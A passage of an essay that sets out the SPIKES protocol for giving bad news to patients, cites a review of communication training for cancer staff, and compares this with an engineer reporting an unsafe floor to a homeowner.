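| Perception | Asks what the patient understands about her illness | Which misunderstanding to correct first |
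| Invitation | Asks how much she wants to know | What to do if she hesitates or gives a vague answer |
| Knowledge | Warns her that bad news is coming, then gives it in small pieces and plain words, checking that she follows | How small the pieces should be and when to stop |
| Emotions | Notices how she reacts and acknowledges it | Whether silence means shock, anger or calm |
| Strategy and summary | Discusses what happens next, if she is ready | Whether she is ready |

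The first four steps turn much of the doctor's concern for the patient into a procedure whose most important parts are questions. The second step would expose a false belief that the doctor had no reason to expect, just as asking how the beam's ends are held would expose the inspector's false belief. The third step is a user setting in the form of a conversation. A program could follow a script for both steps, but it would need to understand the replies.

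The fifth step is different because the doctor has to recognise an emotion before she can use the protocol's advice on responding to it. She may also have to depart from what the patient asked for earlier. A patient who wanted every detail may stop taking anything in after the word "cancer", and the survival figures may have to wait for another day. The doctor has to notice this as it happens, because no level of detail chosen at the start of the meeting can allow for it.

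Trials suggest that doctors and nurses can learn such skills, but the benefit to patients is less clear. A 2018 Cochrane review of 17 trials of communication training for staff who work with cancer patients found that trained staff asked more open questions, showed more empathy and were less likely to give only facts. It found no clear effect on patient satisfaction. These trials covered communication in general rather than SPIKES alone, and satisfaction is a crude measure of whether a patient understood her diagnosis.

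Engineers occasionally have to write something similar. If the beam had failed its check, the engineer would have had to tell the homeowner that her floor was unsafe. A written report could borrow from the third and fourth steps by giving the result and what to do tonight on the first page, along with a phone number for questions, and letting her choose whether to read about the likely cause and the cost of repairs. But if she is too frightened to read past the first line, the engineer won't know, and she may not call.
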